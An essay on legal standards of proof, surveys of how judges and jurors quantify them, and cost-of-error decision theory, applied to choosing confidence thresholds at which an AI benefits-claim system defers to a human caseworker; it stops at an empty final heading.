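# Legal standards of proof as probability thresholds for AI deferral

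## Standards of proof in law and deferral in AI

A standard of proof is a legal rule that sets how strongly the evidence must support a claim before a judge, jury or official may act on it. English-speaking legal systems state these standards in words, such as "more likely than not", "clear and convincing" and "beyond a reasonable doubt". People who build AI systems face a similar problem, which they tend to state in numbers. A system that makes decisions needs a rule for how high its confidence must be for it to act alone rather than hand the decision to a person. Law is an obvious place to look for such a rule because lawyers have argued for centuries about how much doubt is acceptable in a decision and who should bear the harm if it is wrong.

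Suppose a government office uses an AI system to process claims for disability benefit. The system reviews one claimant's medical records and work history and estimates an 85% probability that she does not qualify. It can deny the claim, approve it, or pass the file to a caseworker. If the system's estimates are accurate in the long run, then among a thousand such files about 850 claimants do not qualify and about 150 do. Denying all the claims leaves about 150 people without money they are legally entitled to. Approving them all pays about 850 people who do not qualify. Passing them all on takes up caseworkers' time, which the office presumably bought the system to save.

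The office could choose a cut-off of 80% or 95% according to how many caseworkers it has. Staff time is a legitimate consideration, but if the cut-off has no other basis, the office can give a claimant no reason beyond its workload for why her file fell on the wrong side. A principled cut-off would be based on the harm each possible mistake does and a view about who should bear the risk.

### The ladder of standards

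Common-law systems, in which judges' earlier decisions make up much of the law, have several standards of proof, which can conveniently be ranked from least to most demanding. American law has five main standards.

Reasonable suspicion is the lowest standard. It allows a police officer to stop someone briefly and to pat down their clothes if the officer suspects a weapon. The officer must be able to point to specific facts, not just a hunch. Kansas courts, following the U.S. Supreme Court, place this standard below probable cause and considerably below proof that wrongdoing is more likely than not.

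Police need probable cause to make an arrest or carry out a full search. The textbook chapter *Reasonable Suspicion* describes it as a "fair probability" that the search will turn up evidence or that the person is guilty, but treats it as a lower standard than more likely than not. If that is right, police may lawfully arrest someone who is probably innocent. The low standard is easier to justify because an arrest opens an inquiry, and a court will review the evidence again before anyone goes to prison.

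Preponderance of the evidence, which British lawyers call the balance of probabilities, is the ordinary standard in civil cases. To meet it, a party must show that its claim is more likely true than false. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *E.M.D. Sales, Inc. v. Carrera* (2025), a food distributor argued that it owed its sales representatives no overtime because they were "outside salesmen", whom the overtime law exempts. The trial judge required the company to prove this by clear and convincing evidence, and the company lost. The justices unanimously held that preponderance was the right standard and sent the case back for the appeals court to consider whether the company would have lost under that standard too.

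The next higher standard is clear and convincing evidence. According to the same opinion, American civil courts use it when a statute or the Constitution requires it and, rarely, when the government wants to take unusually coercive action against an individual, such as revoking citizenship. It is typically used to decide whether to commit a person to a mental hospital against their will. In *Addington v. Texas* (1979), the U.S. Supreme Court had to choose a standard for a man whose mother had petitioned for his indefinite confinement. It thought preponderance too weak because a wrongful commitment would injure him much more than a wrongful release would injure the state. It also refused his request for the criminal standard, reasoning that psychiatric diagnosis seldom reaches that kind of certainty and that leaving a sick person untreated does not clearly benefit them. Another reason for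 accepting less proof at the start was that doctors and family would keep observing the patient and so would have many chances to correct a mistake.

In *Colorado v. New Mexico* (1984), the U.S. Supreme Court required clear and convincing evidence from the state that wanted to divert river water, reasoning that this state should bear most, but not all, of the risk of a wrong decision.

Proof beyond a reasonable doubt is the highest standard and is typically required for criminal conviction. Ross's *The Philosophy of Legal Proof* (2024) illustrates how it differs from the civil standard with the example of a sometimes unreliable friend who promises to come for a beer at seven. The friend will more likely than not turn up, but it is still reasonable to doubt it. The same evidence can therefore meet the civil standard but not the criminal one, as when a criminal court acquits a man of sexual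 assault and a civil court later orders him to pay compensation for it.

### Why the standards differ

The U.S. Supreme Court's *In re Winship* (1970) contains the argument that American courts still use to explain why the law has more than one standard of proof. A family court judge in New York had found that a twelve-year-old boy stole $112 from a woman's pocketbook. State law required the judge to decide such cases by a preponderance of the evidence. When the boy's lawyer objected that the proof did not go beyond a reasonable doubt, the judge agreed but replied that the statute required only a preponderance. He ordered the boy into a training school for eighteen months, with yearly extensions possible until the boy turned eighteen. New York's highest court upheld the order by four votes to three and called the difference between the two standards "tenuous". The difference mattered in this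 case because, by the judge's own account, the same proof might not have convicted an adult.

The U.S. Supreme Court reversed. It held that constitutional due process requires the state to prove every element of a crime beyond a reasonable doubt to convict someone, and that a child who faces years of confinement has the same protection.

Justice Harlan agreed and wrote separately to explain the purpose of a standard of proof. A court cannot know for certain what happened in the past, he wrote. It can only form a belief, strong or weak, about what probably happened. Society uses a standard of proof to instruct courts how strong that belief should be in a given type of case. Even a careful court will sometimes convict an innocent person or acquit a guilty one (or, in a civil suit, wrongly find for the plaintiff or the defendant). Changing the standard makes one kind of error less common and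 the other more common. If criminal courts used preponderance, they would free fewer guilty people but convict many more innocent ones. The choice of standard should therefore, in Harlan's words, "reflect an assessment of the comparative social disutility of each" error. In a private suit over money, the two errors are about equally bad, so preponderance fits. In a criminal trial, Harlan thought it far worse to convict the innocent than to free the guilty, so the state must prove much more.

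Nine years later the Court adopted this account in *Addington*, writing that a standard of proof allocates the risk of error between the parties. The argument applies whether or not the decision-maker is human. The benefits system can also err in two directions, and any cut-off trades wrongful denials against wrongful payments, so by Harlan's reasoning the office should begin by asking how bad each error is. The same reasoning can be written as a formula. Scholars were already applying decision theory to standards of proof before *Winship*, and Harlan's opinion cites one of their articles, Kaplan's *Decision Theory and the Factfinding Process* (1968).

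Two other parts of *Winship* are harder to fit into a calculation. Justice Brennan's majority opinion relied on public confidence as well as the harm caused by errors. It argued that the criminal law loses its moral force if people are left wondering whether courts condemn the innocent. A court could strike the ideal balance between the two errors and still fail to earn that confidence. Justice Black, in dissent, objected that the Constitution does not mention reasonable doubt, and that the judges had no power to replace the New York legislature's choice with their own idea of fairness. Whether or not he was right about the Constitution, his objection raises the question of who should weigh a wrongful denial against a wrongful payment at the benefits office. It is not obvious that the company that sold the software should do this.

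### Who loses when the proof falls short

The burden of proof, a separate rule from the standard of proof, determines which side loses if neither meets the standard. Lawyers long used the phrase for two different duties, which the U.S. Supreme Court distinguished in *Director, Office of Workers' Compensation Programs v. Greenwich Collieries* (1994). The burden of production is a party's duty to present evidence for its claim. It can shift to the other side once the first has presented enough evidence to require an answer. The burden of persuasion ordinarily stays with the same party, which loses if the evidence is evenly balanced. "Burden of proof" on its own now usually means the burden of persuasion.

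*Greenwich Collieries* was about benefits. Andrew Ondecko, a coal miner for 31 years, claimed for black lung disease. The widow of Michael Santoro, a dock worker, claimed that an injury at work had led to his death. In both cases, the officials who heard the evidence found it equally strong on each side, at least on some of the issues. Both claimants won because the Department of Labor's "true doubt" rule resolved ties in the claimant's favor. The Supreme Court struck down the rule by six votes to three. It held that a federal statute puts the burden of proof on whoever asks for an order, and that a person seeking benefits does not meet that burden if their evidence is only as strong as the other side's.

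The opposite rule applies to veterans. When the evidence on a veteran's disability claim is in "approximate balance", a statute requires the Department of Veterans Affairs to give the veteran the benefit of the doubt, a policy that goes back to the years after the Civil War. A miner and a veteran with equally balanced evidence therefore get opposite answers. Someone must still decide whether the evidence is balanced, as the U.S. Supreme Court's *Bufkin v. Collins* (2025) shows. One doctor had diagnosed Joshua Bufkin with post-traumatic stress disorder, two had found that he did not have it, and a fourth thought that he did but that other doctors might disagree. The veterans' appeals board gave most weight to one of the doctors who had found against him, decided that the evidence was not in balance, and denied the claim. The Supreme Court held that a reviewing court should set aside such a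 judgment only for clear error.

The effect of an AI system's 85% estimate that the claimant does not qualify depends on which of these regimes it works under. If she must show on the balance of probabilities that she qualifies, she loses, and the veterans' rule would hardly help her, since 85 to 15 is not close to a tie. If the office must instead prove by clear and convincing evidence that she does *not* qualify, 85% might or might not be enough, because the wording of the standard does not specify a probability.

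The burden of production also matters here. Perhaps the figure is as high as 85% only because the file lacks a specialist's report. In an ordinary lawsuit, the claimant would have to supply that report, but the veterans' department has a legal duty to help claimants gather their evidence. A system that denies the claim without asking for the report in effect treats its absence as evidence against her.

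### Degrees of belief, thresholds and deferral

The 85% needs interpreting because the claimant already either qualifies or does not, just as the accused in a trial either did it or did not. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Legal Probabilism* (2021), most scholars who analyse trials with probability theory treat the probability of a disputed fact as a degree of belief, meaning how confident one should be in the claim given the evidence. Critics object that such numbers are subjective and ultimately arbitrary. Defenders reply that a degree of belief should rest on a conscientious look at the evidence, including statistics where they exist, and that a range is enough where an exact figure would be falsely precise. Scholars who analyse trials this way are a minority in their field, and their opponents raise other objections, some of them much more fundamental.

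Even someone who accepts degrees of belief can easily attach the number to the wrong claim. In the encyclopedia's example, blood from a crime scene matches a defendant, and 5% of unconnected people would match by chance. Suppose that the other circumstances made the defendant only 1% likely to be the source before the test. Among 10,000 people in that position, 100 are sources and match, while about 495 of the rest match by coincidence. A match therefore makes the defendant about 17% likely to be the source, not 95%, as the 5% figure might suggest. The benefits system could go wrong in the same way if its 85% measured how closely a file resembles the files of ineligible people, because the office needs the probability that this claimant is ineligible, given her file.

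Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and how often the claims turn out true. When a well-calibrated system reports 85%, it is right about 85% of the time. Calibration is a property of many answers taken together, so no single file can confirm or refute it. It is also not enough for good decisions. If 85% of all applicants were ineligible, a system could report an 85% chance of ineligibility for every one of them and be perfectly calibrated, but this would not help the office decide which applicants to pay.

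A threshold is the probability above which an action is allowed. Different actions can have different thresholds, so the benefits system might have one for denying a claim and another for approving it, with a range in between where neither is allowed.

Within that band the system defers rather than deciding the matter itself. It can abstain, which means giving no answer or taking no action, or escalate, which means passing the decision and the relevant information to a person or another authority. If the system abstains and nobody else takes up the claimant's case, the outcome depends on the default, which is what happens when neither the system nor a reviewer acts. In a benefits office the default is probably that she receives no money, so abstaining may amount to denying her claim without notice. If the system escalates, a caseworker can review her claim, provided the caseworker has time.

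Courts have no such band at the end of a trial. As Ross points out, a judge cannot finish with a "maybe" and must decide whether the accused goes to prison or whether a child stays with the family. Legal standards developed as rules for people who had to decide, and the burden of proof settled ties. An AI system's position differs from a court's mainly in that the system can defer, so no legal standard can serve, unaltered, as a rule for when to escalate.

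Using legal standards of proof as thresholds for AI deferral raises three separate questions. The first is what the legal words mean as numbers, which is a factual question about the people who use them. The justices in *Addington* knew of no directly relevant studies and suspected that the middle standard was the least well understood, but surveys now exist. The second is what the numbers ought to be. Even if every judge agreed on a figure for "clear and convincing", it could still be the wrong figure for deciding to stop someone's income. The third is whether an AI system can apply the number. Harlan quoted the evidence scholar John Henry Wigmore's remark that nobody had yet invented a way to measure the intensity of human belief. An AI system will give a percentage whenever someone asks for it, but only experiments can show whether that percentage matches how often the system is right,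 and whether the system passes the file on when the percentage falls short.

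## What numbers judges and jurors give to the verbal standards

Before *Addington*, several hundred American judges had told researchers what probability they attached to two of the three trial standards, "beyond a reasonable doubt" and "preponderance of the evidence". The justices in *Addington* found no study that compared all three. Later questionnaires covered more standards.

### Surveys of judges

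Simon and Mahan (1971), in *Quantifying Burdens of Proof*, compared the answers of judges, who replied by post, with those of jurors and students. According to Seltzer, Canan, Cannon and colleagues (2016), in *Legal Standards by the Numbers*, the questionnaire went to 1,200 state and federal judges, and a third of them responded. Each marked a scale from 0 to 10, in half-point steps, to show how probable a defendant's guilt would have to be for a conviction. The average was 8.9, or 89%, but of the 347 judges who answered this question, 106 marked 10, which taken literally means certainty, and 108 marked 8 or lower.

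The same judges averaged 6.1 for preponderance, and more than half marked 5.5. The scale probably explains some of the excess over 50%, because 5.5 was the closest mark available to a judge who understood the standard as "anything over 50%".

In 1981 the legal scholar C.M.A. McCauliff wrote to every federal judge, including the justices of the Supreme Court. The 171 who put a percentage on proof beyond a reasonable doubt gave an average of 90.3%. *Quantifying Reasonable Doubt* (Pi, Parisi and Luppi, 2019) lists some of the individual answers: 56 judges said 90%, 31 said 95%, 21 said 100%, 14 said 80% and one said 50%.

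The most recent of these surveys, by Seltzer and colleagues, questioned 124 judges at training conferences between 2007 and 2012. All but three sat in state courts. Nearly everyone in the room filled in the form, so the survey avoids low response, the main weakness of postal surveys, but judges who attend conferences are not a random sample of all judges. The judges chose percentages in steps of five. In the results below, the standard deviation measures how widely the answers scatter around the average. If the answers follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of them lie within one standard deviation of the average.

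| Standard | Mean (%) | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable articulable suspicion | 42.1 | 22.5 |
| Probable cause | 49.7 | 16.6 |
| Preponderance of the evidence | 54.4 | 5.4 |
| Substantial probability | 55.3 | 17.6 |
| Clear and convincing evidence | 73.4 | 10.6 |
| Beyond a reasonable doubt | 90.1 | 7.0 |

("Substantial probability" is a test that courts in Washington, D.C. use when deciding whether to hold a defendant in jail before trial. They place it above probable cause.)

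The average for reasonable doubt has hardly changed in four decades, and it differs little between elected and appointed judges or between new and experienced ones. The averages for the lower standards are less stable. Reasonable suspicion, for example, averaged about 31% among the federal judges McCauliff surveyed and 42% among the mostly state judges at the conferences.

The numbers for probable cause and preponderance are almost the same, although the law treats probable cause as the easier standard to meet. Seltzer and colleagues call this a mistaken conflation that could have serious legal consequences. A judge who conflated the two would refuse a search warrant unless the police showed they were more likely right than wrong. The mistake is easy to make because of the word "probable". The District of Columbia Court of Appeals once said it is hard to see how a cause can be "probable"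 if the officer's belief need not be more likely true than false.

Judges also disagree about probable cause more than the two averages suggest. The standard deviation of their answers is three times that for preponderance, and if the answers followed a bell curve, about a quarter of the judges put probable cause above 60%. Their answers for reasonable suspicion vary even more. Judges apply both standards without a jury when they rule on stops, searches and arrests, so whether a search is found lawful could depend on which judge hears the case. Judges agree much more about the standards that decide trials. This may be partly because courts define preponderance as "more likely than not", which implies a probability just over 50%. Disagreement about reasonable doubt is also limited because no answer can exceed 100%.

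These figures describe American courts and may not hold elsewhere. Swiss law has a single standard, "full conviction", for civil and criminal cases. Schweizer (2013), in *The civil standard of proof*, directly asked Swiss judges and judicial clerks what they required in civil cases, and they gave a high threshold.

### Jurors and the public

Simon and Mahan put the same questions to 69 people on jury duty in Champaign County, Illinois, and to 88 sociology students, after both groups had listened to a recorded homicide trial and deliberated on it. For reasonable doubt, the students averaged 8.9, the same as the judges, while the jurors averaged 7.9. For preponderance, the jurors averaged 7.7 and the students 7.6. The jurors' averages for the two standards were only 0.2 points apart, compared with almost three points for the judges. Taken literally, the jurors' answers would require someone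 suing over an unpaid bill to prove the claim almost as strongly as a prosecutor must prove a murder. When asked what probability a jury would have in mind under the preponderance standard, the judges guessed 6.2 on average, well below the jurors' 7.7.

Only eight of the 69 jurors marked 8, the point on the scale nearest their average for reasonable doubt. Twenty-five marked 10, and eleven marked 5 or lower. A jury drawn from this group could easily include both someone who demands certainty and someone who would convict on even odds.

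Irwin Horowitz and Laird Kirkpatrick reported a much lower figure in 1996. They had 480 jury-eligible adults listen to a taped murder trial and deliberate in juries of six. According to *Reasonable Doubt* (Contarino, 2021), each jury received one of five instructions. One told jurors that the proof must leave them "firmly convinced" of guilt, another told them that they must not "waver or vacillate", and a third left reasonable doubt undefined. Seltzer and colleagues report that the participants put the prosecution's burden at 61%, about where the judges of 1971 put the civil standard.

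Other lay samples are closer to the judges. In a small survey in the Second Circuit's *Vargas v. Keane* (1996), the average juror's threshold ranged from 79.4% to 93.9% depending on the instruction, excluding one badly worded version. According to the opinion, the sample was too small for firm conclusions. Training in probability does not seem to produce agreement. Seltzer and colleagues describe a survey of 130 college-educated business professionals whose answers ranged from 50% to 99.9% even after such training.

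The public also discounts the words of experts outside law. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change reserves "very likely" for probabilities above 90%, but the 556 respondents to a survey that Seltzer and colleagues also review took the phrase to mean 65% to 75%. Readers understood best when they saw the phrase and the number together.

### Why different methods give different numbers

Researchers have at least four ways of attaching a number to a standard, and the choice affects the result, so some of the gap between 61% and 90% may come from the method used rather than from a difference between lay people and judges.

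Most surveys ask for a number. This is easy, but it assumes that people can report by introspection a percentage they may never have used. Asking may also change how they decide. Simon and Mahan had half their participants estimate the probability of guilt before giving a verdict, while the rest gave the verdict first. Among jurors, 51% of those who began with the verdict voted guilty, against 38% of those who began with a probability. Among students, the figures were 20% and 9%. The juror groups were small, with 37 and 32 people, so the effect could be chance. If it is real, asking for a probability makes jurors more cautious about convicting.

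A researcher can instead ask how bad each kind of error is and compute a threshold from the answer. Someone who thinks convicting an innocent person is ten times worse than freeing a guilty one should convict only when the probability of guilt is above about 91%. *On Informing Jurors of Potential Sanctions* (Teitcher, 2017) cites studies in which undergraduates and jury-eligible adults rated the two errors about equally bad, which implies a threshold of only 50%. Yet students like these may ask for 89% when questioned directly about proof. Either people's views about the two errors do not determine how much proof they want, or at least one of the questions does not measure what they think.

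Teitcher's own experiments infer the threshold from verdicts. Participants read a short summary of a criminal case, voted guilty or not guilty, and said how likely they thought it was that the defendant did it. Teitcher then fitted a curve to these pairs of answers, using the equation

log(p / (1 − p)) = a + bx

where x is the likelihood of guilt that a participant states, p is the chance that someone who states it votes guilty, and a and b are the numbers that make the curve fit best. The threshold is the value of x at which a guilty vote and an acquittal are equally likely. At that point p is one half and the left side is zero, so x = −a/b.

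In the first experiment, 102 people recruited online read about an employee accused of stealing $5,200 from a company safe. In one version, a security guard also died. The implied threshold was 69% for theft and 75% for theft with manslaughter. A second experiment, with 297 people, also varied whether the judge announced a light sentence, a heavy one or none. The thresholds in its six groups ranged from 59% to 80%. Participants expected longer prison terms for manslaughter, but Teitcher found no reliable sign that they demanded more proof.

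That null result is weak evidence. The 59% estimate has a margin of error from 36% to 74%, so the study could easily have missed a real ten-point difference between groups. But the result does fit what judges say about themselves. Simon and Mahan's judges required 9.2 out of 10 to convict for murder and 8.7 for petty larceny, a small gap given how much more a wrongly convicted murder defendant loses.

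Inferring thresholds from verdicts doesn't require people to know their own thresholds, but it assumes that the likelihood they report is the belief that led to their vote. Someone who has decided to convict may well report a higher likelihood to match, and the method would then overstate the threshold.

The fourth method drops the assumption that a person has one exact number in mind. Dhami (2008), in *On measuring quantitative interpretations of reasonable doubt*, treated "reasonable doubt" as a fuzzy range, the way "tall" covers some heights fully and others only partly. Dhami, Lundrigan and Mueller-Johnson (2015), in *Instructions on Reasonable Doubt*, used this method by showing participants 21 percentages, from 0 to 100 in steps of five. Participants rated how well each could stand in for the phrase, from "not at all" to "absolutely". The ratings yield a minimum, a peak (the best-fitting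 value) and a spread. According to Dhami and colleagues, earlier work of this kind found that a single person may accept anything from around 50% to over 90% as a reading of reasonable doubt.

For the 2015 study, Dhami and colleagues recruited 200 employees of a British pharmaceutical company. One group read an instruction describing proof on which a reasonable person would be "willing to act" in important affairs. Their direct numerical answers averaged 89%, while the peak of their fuzzy range averaged 95%. According to the researchers, the direct question concerns the *least* that would do, whereas the peak is the value that fits best. A second group read that a reasonable doubt is one that would make such a person "hesitate to act". Their peak was 79%, but their direct answer was only 40%. The 40% is hard to interpret because this group was asked directly how much *doubt* would make them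 hesitate. Some participants may have been giving an amount of doubt, in which case the corresponding level of proof would be nearer 60%.

Dhami's earlier paper compared direct questions, thresholds computed from costs, and fuzzy ranges within one experiment. The three methods gave significantly different and uncorrelated answers, so a person who looked strict on one might look lenient on another. Yet all three predicted verdicts equally well, which makes it hard to name one as the true measure and gives reason to doubt that a survey average is the number behind a standard. Dhami suggests that each method may capture a different aspect of the standard.

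### Telling jurors a number

A court could state the standard of proof as a percentage instead of in words. In 1985 Dorothy Kagehiro and Clark Stanton tested this by giving mock jurors the same facts and changing only the standard in the instructions. Pi and colleagues report the results. With ordinary legal definitions, 31% of participants found for the side with the burden of proof under preponderance, 38% under clear and convincing evidence and 43% under reasonable doubt. The differences were not statistically significant, and they went in the wrong direction, since a stricter standard should make it harder for that side to win. When the instructions set the standards at 51%, 71% and 91%, the figures were 66%, 52% and 31%, respectively.

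Among people who heard the legal definition of preponderance, the easiest standard, 31% found for the plaintiff. The rate was the same among people who heard that they must be 91% sure, the numerical version of the hardest standard. This matches what the Illinois jurors told Simon and Mahan, and it suggests that the main confusion may be about the civil standard rather than the criminal one.

It is less clear whether numbers help when a judge adds them to the usual words. In one of the 1985 experiments the combination did not work, possibly because the legal definition came first. *Defining the Standard of Proof in Jury Instructions* (Kagehiro, 1990) reports that it did work, with verdicts for plaintiffs falling as the standard rose. *Adding a numerical description to civil standard of proof jury instructions* (McKinlay, 2017) tested whether it helped to add "51%" to the verbal standard,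 asking 67 law students to decide a mock civil case in which the evidence made liability 70%, 51% or 50.01% likely. According to its subtitle, probabilistic evidence "still defies correct liability assignment", so people can know the exact threshold and still be reluctant to hold someone liable on a statistic.

Verbal instructions do influence jurors, though not reliably in the direction that the law intends. The two American instructions that Dhami and colleagues tested produced very different readings, and Seltzer and colleagues describe an experiment with 645 students in which the definition of reasonable doubt affected verdicts as expected. Pi and colleagues therefore go further than the evidence allows when they argue that verbal formulations, by their nature, have no measurable effect on jurors. Numbers did better in Kagehiro and Stanton's experiment, but it shows only that groups shift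 in the right direction, not that a juror told to be 91% sure actually convicts at 91%.

### Numbers in court

Judges have long been wary of percentages. More than 90% of the judges in the 1971 study opposed having jurors estimate a probability and the court use it to determine guilt. The Supreme Court has described probable cause as incapable of "quantification into percentages". Judge Richard Posner, in *United States v. Hall* (1988), thought numerical probabilities useful in investing, gambling and science but unlikely to help a jury deliberate. Laurence Tribe had argued in 1971 that mathematics at trial can overwhelm the other evidence.

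Some judges have nonetheless found numbers useful for their own reasoning. In *United States v. Fatico* (1978), Judge Jack Weinstein had to decide how strongly the government must prove that a defendant belonged to an organised-crime family before membership could lengthen his sentence. He polled the ten judges of his district. Those who gave a figure for reasonable doubt put it between 76% and 95%. One judge put the supposedly intermediate standard, "clear, unequivocal and convincing", at 90% and reasonable doubt at 85%.

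In *In re As.H.* (2004), an appeals court reversed a trial judge's finding of guilt against a juvenile that rested on one uncertain identification. Three young men had robbed a woman on a street in Washington, D.C., and about a month later she picked the juvenile out of a set of photographs. She rated her certainty at "seven or eight" out of ten, and there was no other evidence against him. The appeals court split two to one and relied partly on Simon and Mahan. It reasoned that "very few judges, if any" would accept 80% as proof beyond a reasonable doubt, and that all of them would reject 70%. Judge Michael Farrell dissented, calling the effort to quantify the standard "a search for fool's gold".

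The majority may have reached the right result, but it misread the survey. In Simon and Mahan's table, 31% of judges marked 8 or lower and 8% marked 7 or lower. The court also compared two different quantities, how sure the woman felt about a face and how probable the judges thought guilt must be after all the evidence. A witness who feels 80% sure may be right much more or much less than 80% of the time, and the court must decide how far to trust her.

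Two Nevada cases suggest that the size of the number matters as well as its use. In *McCullough v. State* (1983), the state's highest court reversed a conviction because the trial judge had told jurors that reasonable doubt was about "seven and a half" on a ten-point scale. In *Lord v. State* (1991), which Contarino cites, a prosecutor had suggested 90% to 95%, and the court found that this had not prejudiced the defendant. Jurors presumably take a judge's figure more seriously than a prosecutor's, but a low number also gives a defendant more to complain about.

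### From an average to a threshold

An office that wanted a threshold for its benefits system could look up "clear and convincing evidence" in the table and find 73%. If the system then estimated an 85% chance that a claimant does not qualify, that would be enough to deny her claim. Most of the judges would agree, but if their answers followed a bell curve, roughly one in seven would set the standard above 85% and rule for her. The average gives the office no reason to side with the majority. In court, her result would depend partly on which judge she gets. Software could remove that luck by applying one cut-off to every file, but a badly chosen cut-off would then affect every claimant.

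Contarino comes close to treating the judges' average as the correct answer. The article opposes writing a percentage into jury instructions, but it takes about 90% as a baseline and calls any lower reading of reasonable doubt incorrect. This position has some merit because judges know the law, their average has been stable for decades, and a defendant should not face a weaker standard because a jury is deciding the case. But the same kind of survey puts probable cause almost level with preponderance, and nobody concludes from that that the judges' average defines the law. Seltzer and colleagues conclude that the judges are mistaken. If doctrine can correct the average for probable cause, the average for reasonable doubt also needs support from outside the survey.

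Surveys show how people use the verbal standards, which helps anyone trying to write clear instructions, but they cannot show how much risk of error a decision should carry. A judge who convicts at 80% accepts up to a one-in-five chance that the defendant is innocent, while one who requires 95% accepts up to one in twenty. Choosing a threshold requires a view about how much worse it is to convict an innocent person than to free a guilty one, and the surveyed judges did not have to give that view.

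## Setting a threshold from the costs of error

Kaplan's 1968 article, which Justice Harlan cited in *Winship*, turns a view about the two errors into a threshold with a few lines of algebra. Let p be the probability that a defendant is guilty. A judge who convicts has a 1 − p chance of punishing an innocent person, and a judge who acquits has a p chance of freeing a guilty one. Multiplying each chance by the cost of that error gives the expected cost of each verdict:

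expected cost of convicting = (1 − p) × cost of a wrongful conviction

expected cost of acquitting = p × cost of a wrongful acquittal

The judge should convict when convicting has the lower expected cost. Koppl (2018) states the same rule from the other side: convict if and only if the expected costs of acquittal exceed its expected benefits. Rearranging the terms gives

p / (1 − p) > cost of a wrongful conviction / cost of a wrongful acquittal

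The left side is the odds of guilt, so a probability of 75% becomes odds of 3 to 1. The right side is the error-cost ratio, which is the cost of wrongly acting divided by the cost of wrongly not acting. Calling that ratio r, the judge should convict when

p > r / (r + 1)

If the two errors are equally bad, r is 1 and the threshold is 0.5, which matches the preponderance standard. If a wrongful conviction is nine times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 0.9.

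The best-known ratio comes from William Blackstone, the eighteenth-century English jurist, who thought it better to let ten guilty people go than to make one innocent person suffer. If that means a wrongful conviction is ten times as bad as a wrongful acquittal, the threshold is 10/11, or about 91%. Jellema (2025), in *Standards of Proof for Future Crimes and Decision Theory*, mentions Voltaire's ratio of two to one and Benjamin Franklin's of a hundred to one, which give thresholds of about 67% and 99%. Volokh's *n Guilty Men* notes that the command in Exodus not to slay the innocent could imply an infinite ratio, which would make certainty necessary for conviction.

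The formula can also be used to find the ratio that a threshold implies. The judges in the survey by Seltzer and colleagues put proof beyond reasonable doubt at about 90%, which implies a ratio of about nine, close to Blackstone's. The benefits system's 85% corresponds to odds of 5.7 to 1, so denying the claim makes sense only if a wrongful denial is less than 5.7 times as bad as a wrongful payment. People at the office may disagree about whether it is, but they would be weighing harm to claimants against harm to public funds instead of debating whether 80% or 95% sounds strict enough.

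### Why a threshold does not fix the ratio of errors

If Blackstone's sentence is read as a target, courts should free ten guilty people for every innocent person they convict. A threshold of about 0.9 will achieve that ratio only by luck. Suppose 1,000 people stand trial before courts whose probabilities are well calibrated and whose threshold is 0.9. In 800 cases the evidence makes guilt 95% probable, and in the other 200 it makes guilt 30% probable. The courts convict the 800, of whom about 40 are innocent. They acquit the 200, of whom about 60 are guilty, which makes about 1.5 wrongful acquittals for each wrongful conviction.

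With the same threshold but different evidence, guilt might be 95% probable in 100 cases and 85% probable in 900. The courts would then convict 100 people, about 5 of them innocent, and acquit 900, about 765 of them guilty. The ratio of guilty people acquitted to innocent people convicted would now be 153 to 1.

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a threshold of 0.9 means only that, on average, at most 10% of convictions and at most 90% of acquittals should be wrong. The actual error rates depend on the mix of cases. Jellema adds that the ratio between the two kinds of error also depends on how accurately courts judge the evidence and on other rules that favour defendants, such as those that exclude some evidence. It would also be hard to check whether a legal system had achieved its target ratio. In *When the ‘Not-Guilty’ Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) counts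 more than two dozen careful studies of false convictions but virtually no well-designed study of false acquittals.

The threshold does control the total expected cost. In the second set of cases, courts with a threshold of 0.5 would convict all 1,000 people, about 140 of them innocent. They would therefore make about 140 errors, compared with 770 in the stricter courts. A threshold of 0.5 minimises the expected number of errors for any mix of cases. But if each wrongful conviction counts ten times as much as a wrongful acquittal, convicting everyone has an expected cost of 1,400 units, compared with 815 under the stricter threshold.

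MIT OpenCourseWare's *Session 13*, a handout on Kaplan's article, raises an objection that the same example helps answer. Jurors might think their job is to find the truth, not to maximise utility. But jurors who cared only about being right as often as possible should convict whenever guilt is more likely than not. Hardly anyone wants that in a criminal trial, so the stricter standard must already rest on some view about the costs of error. Pi and colleagues make this explicit by defining reasonable doubt as the standard that minimises the expected social cost of the two errors combined.

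### Counting correct decisions

Kaplan's rule accounts for the harm of mistakes but ignores the value of getting a case right. Jellema credits a fuller formula, which includes that value, to Tribe's *Trial by Mathematics* (1971), although Tribe was wary of using mathematics at trial. The formula needs a utility, written U, for each of the four possible outcomes, expressing how good or bad that outcome is compared with the others.

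expected utility of convicting = p × U(true conviction) + (1 − p) × U(false conviction)

expected utility of acquitting = p × U(false acquittal) + (1 − p) × U(true acquittal)

Günther (2026), in *Bayesian Decision Theory Can Guide Legal Factfinding*, works through the algebra. The judge should convict when p is greater than

A / (A + B)

where A = U(true acquittal) − U(false conviction), and B = U(true conviction) − U(false acquittal). A is how much depends on the verdict if the defendant is innocent, and B is how much depends on it if the defendant is guilty.

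Jellema gives an example with values that the legal scholar Erik Lillquist proposed in 2002: 0 for a true acquittal, 1 for a true conviction, −1 for a false acquittal and −10 for a false conviction. A is then 10 and B is 2, so the threshold is 10/12, or 83%. This is eight points below Kaplan's figure, even though Lillquist kept Blackstone's ten-to-one ratio. In 2009, Larry Laudan and Harry Saunders compared several proposals that all made a false conviction ten times as bad as a false acquittal. The threshold ranged from 55% to 95%, depending on the values for correct verdicts. They thought some plausible values would push it below 50%.

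Blackstone's ratio alone is therefore a much weaker guide to the threshold than it seems. Subtracting 10 from each of Lillquist's four values changes the values of the two errors to −11 and −20, a ratio of less than two to one, but the threshold stays at 83% because A and B do not change.

A simple repair is to measure the cost of each error as the shortfall from the correct decision *about the same person*. Lillquist's costs are then 10 and 2, the ratio is 5, and Kaplan's formula gives 5/6, the same 83%. Laudan and Saunders rejected a move of this kind. They argued that counting every correct verdict as zero leaves out the fact that a true conviction delivers deserved punishment and a true acquittal does not. They may be right about the value of the two outcomes, but that difference cannot affect the verdict. The defendant is already either guilty or innocent, so a judge never chooses between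 a true conviction and a true acquittal.

The choice of baseline can change what happens to the claimant whose file the benefits system scored at 85%. Suppose the office assigns these values:

| | She qualifies | She does not qualify |
|---|---|---|
| Deny | −5 | 0 |
| Approve | 0 | −1 |

The ratio is 5, so the threshold is 83% and the system denies the claim. But someone at the office might object that even a correct denial does some harm, because people who narrowly fail to qualify are often short of money too. If a correct denial scores −0.5, refusing an ineligible person gains only half a unit over paying her. The scores for the two errors haven't changed, but the ratio rises to 10 and the threshold to 91%, so 85% is no longer enough to deny the claim.

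### Where the costs come from

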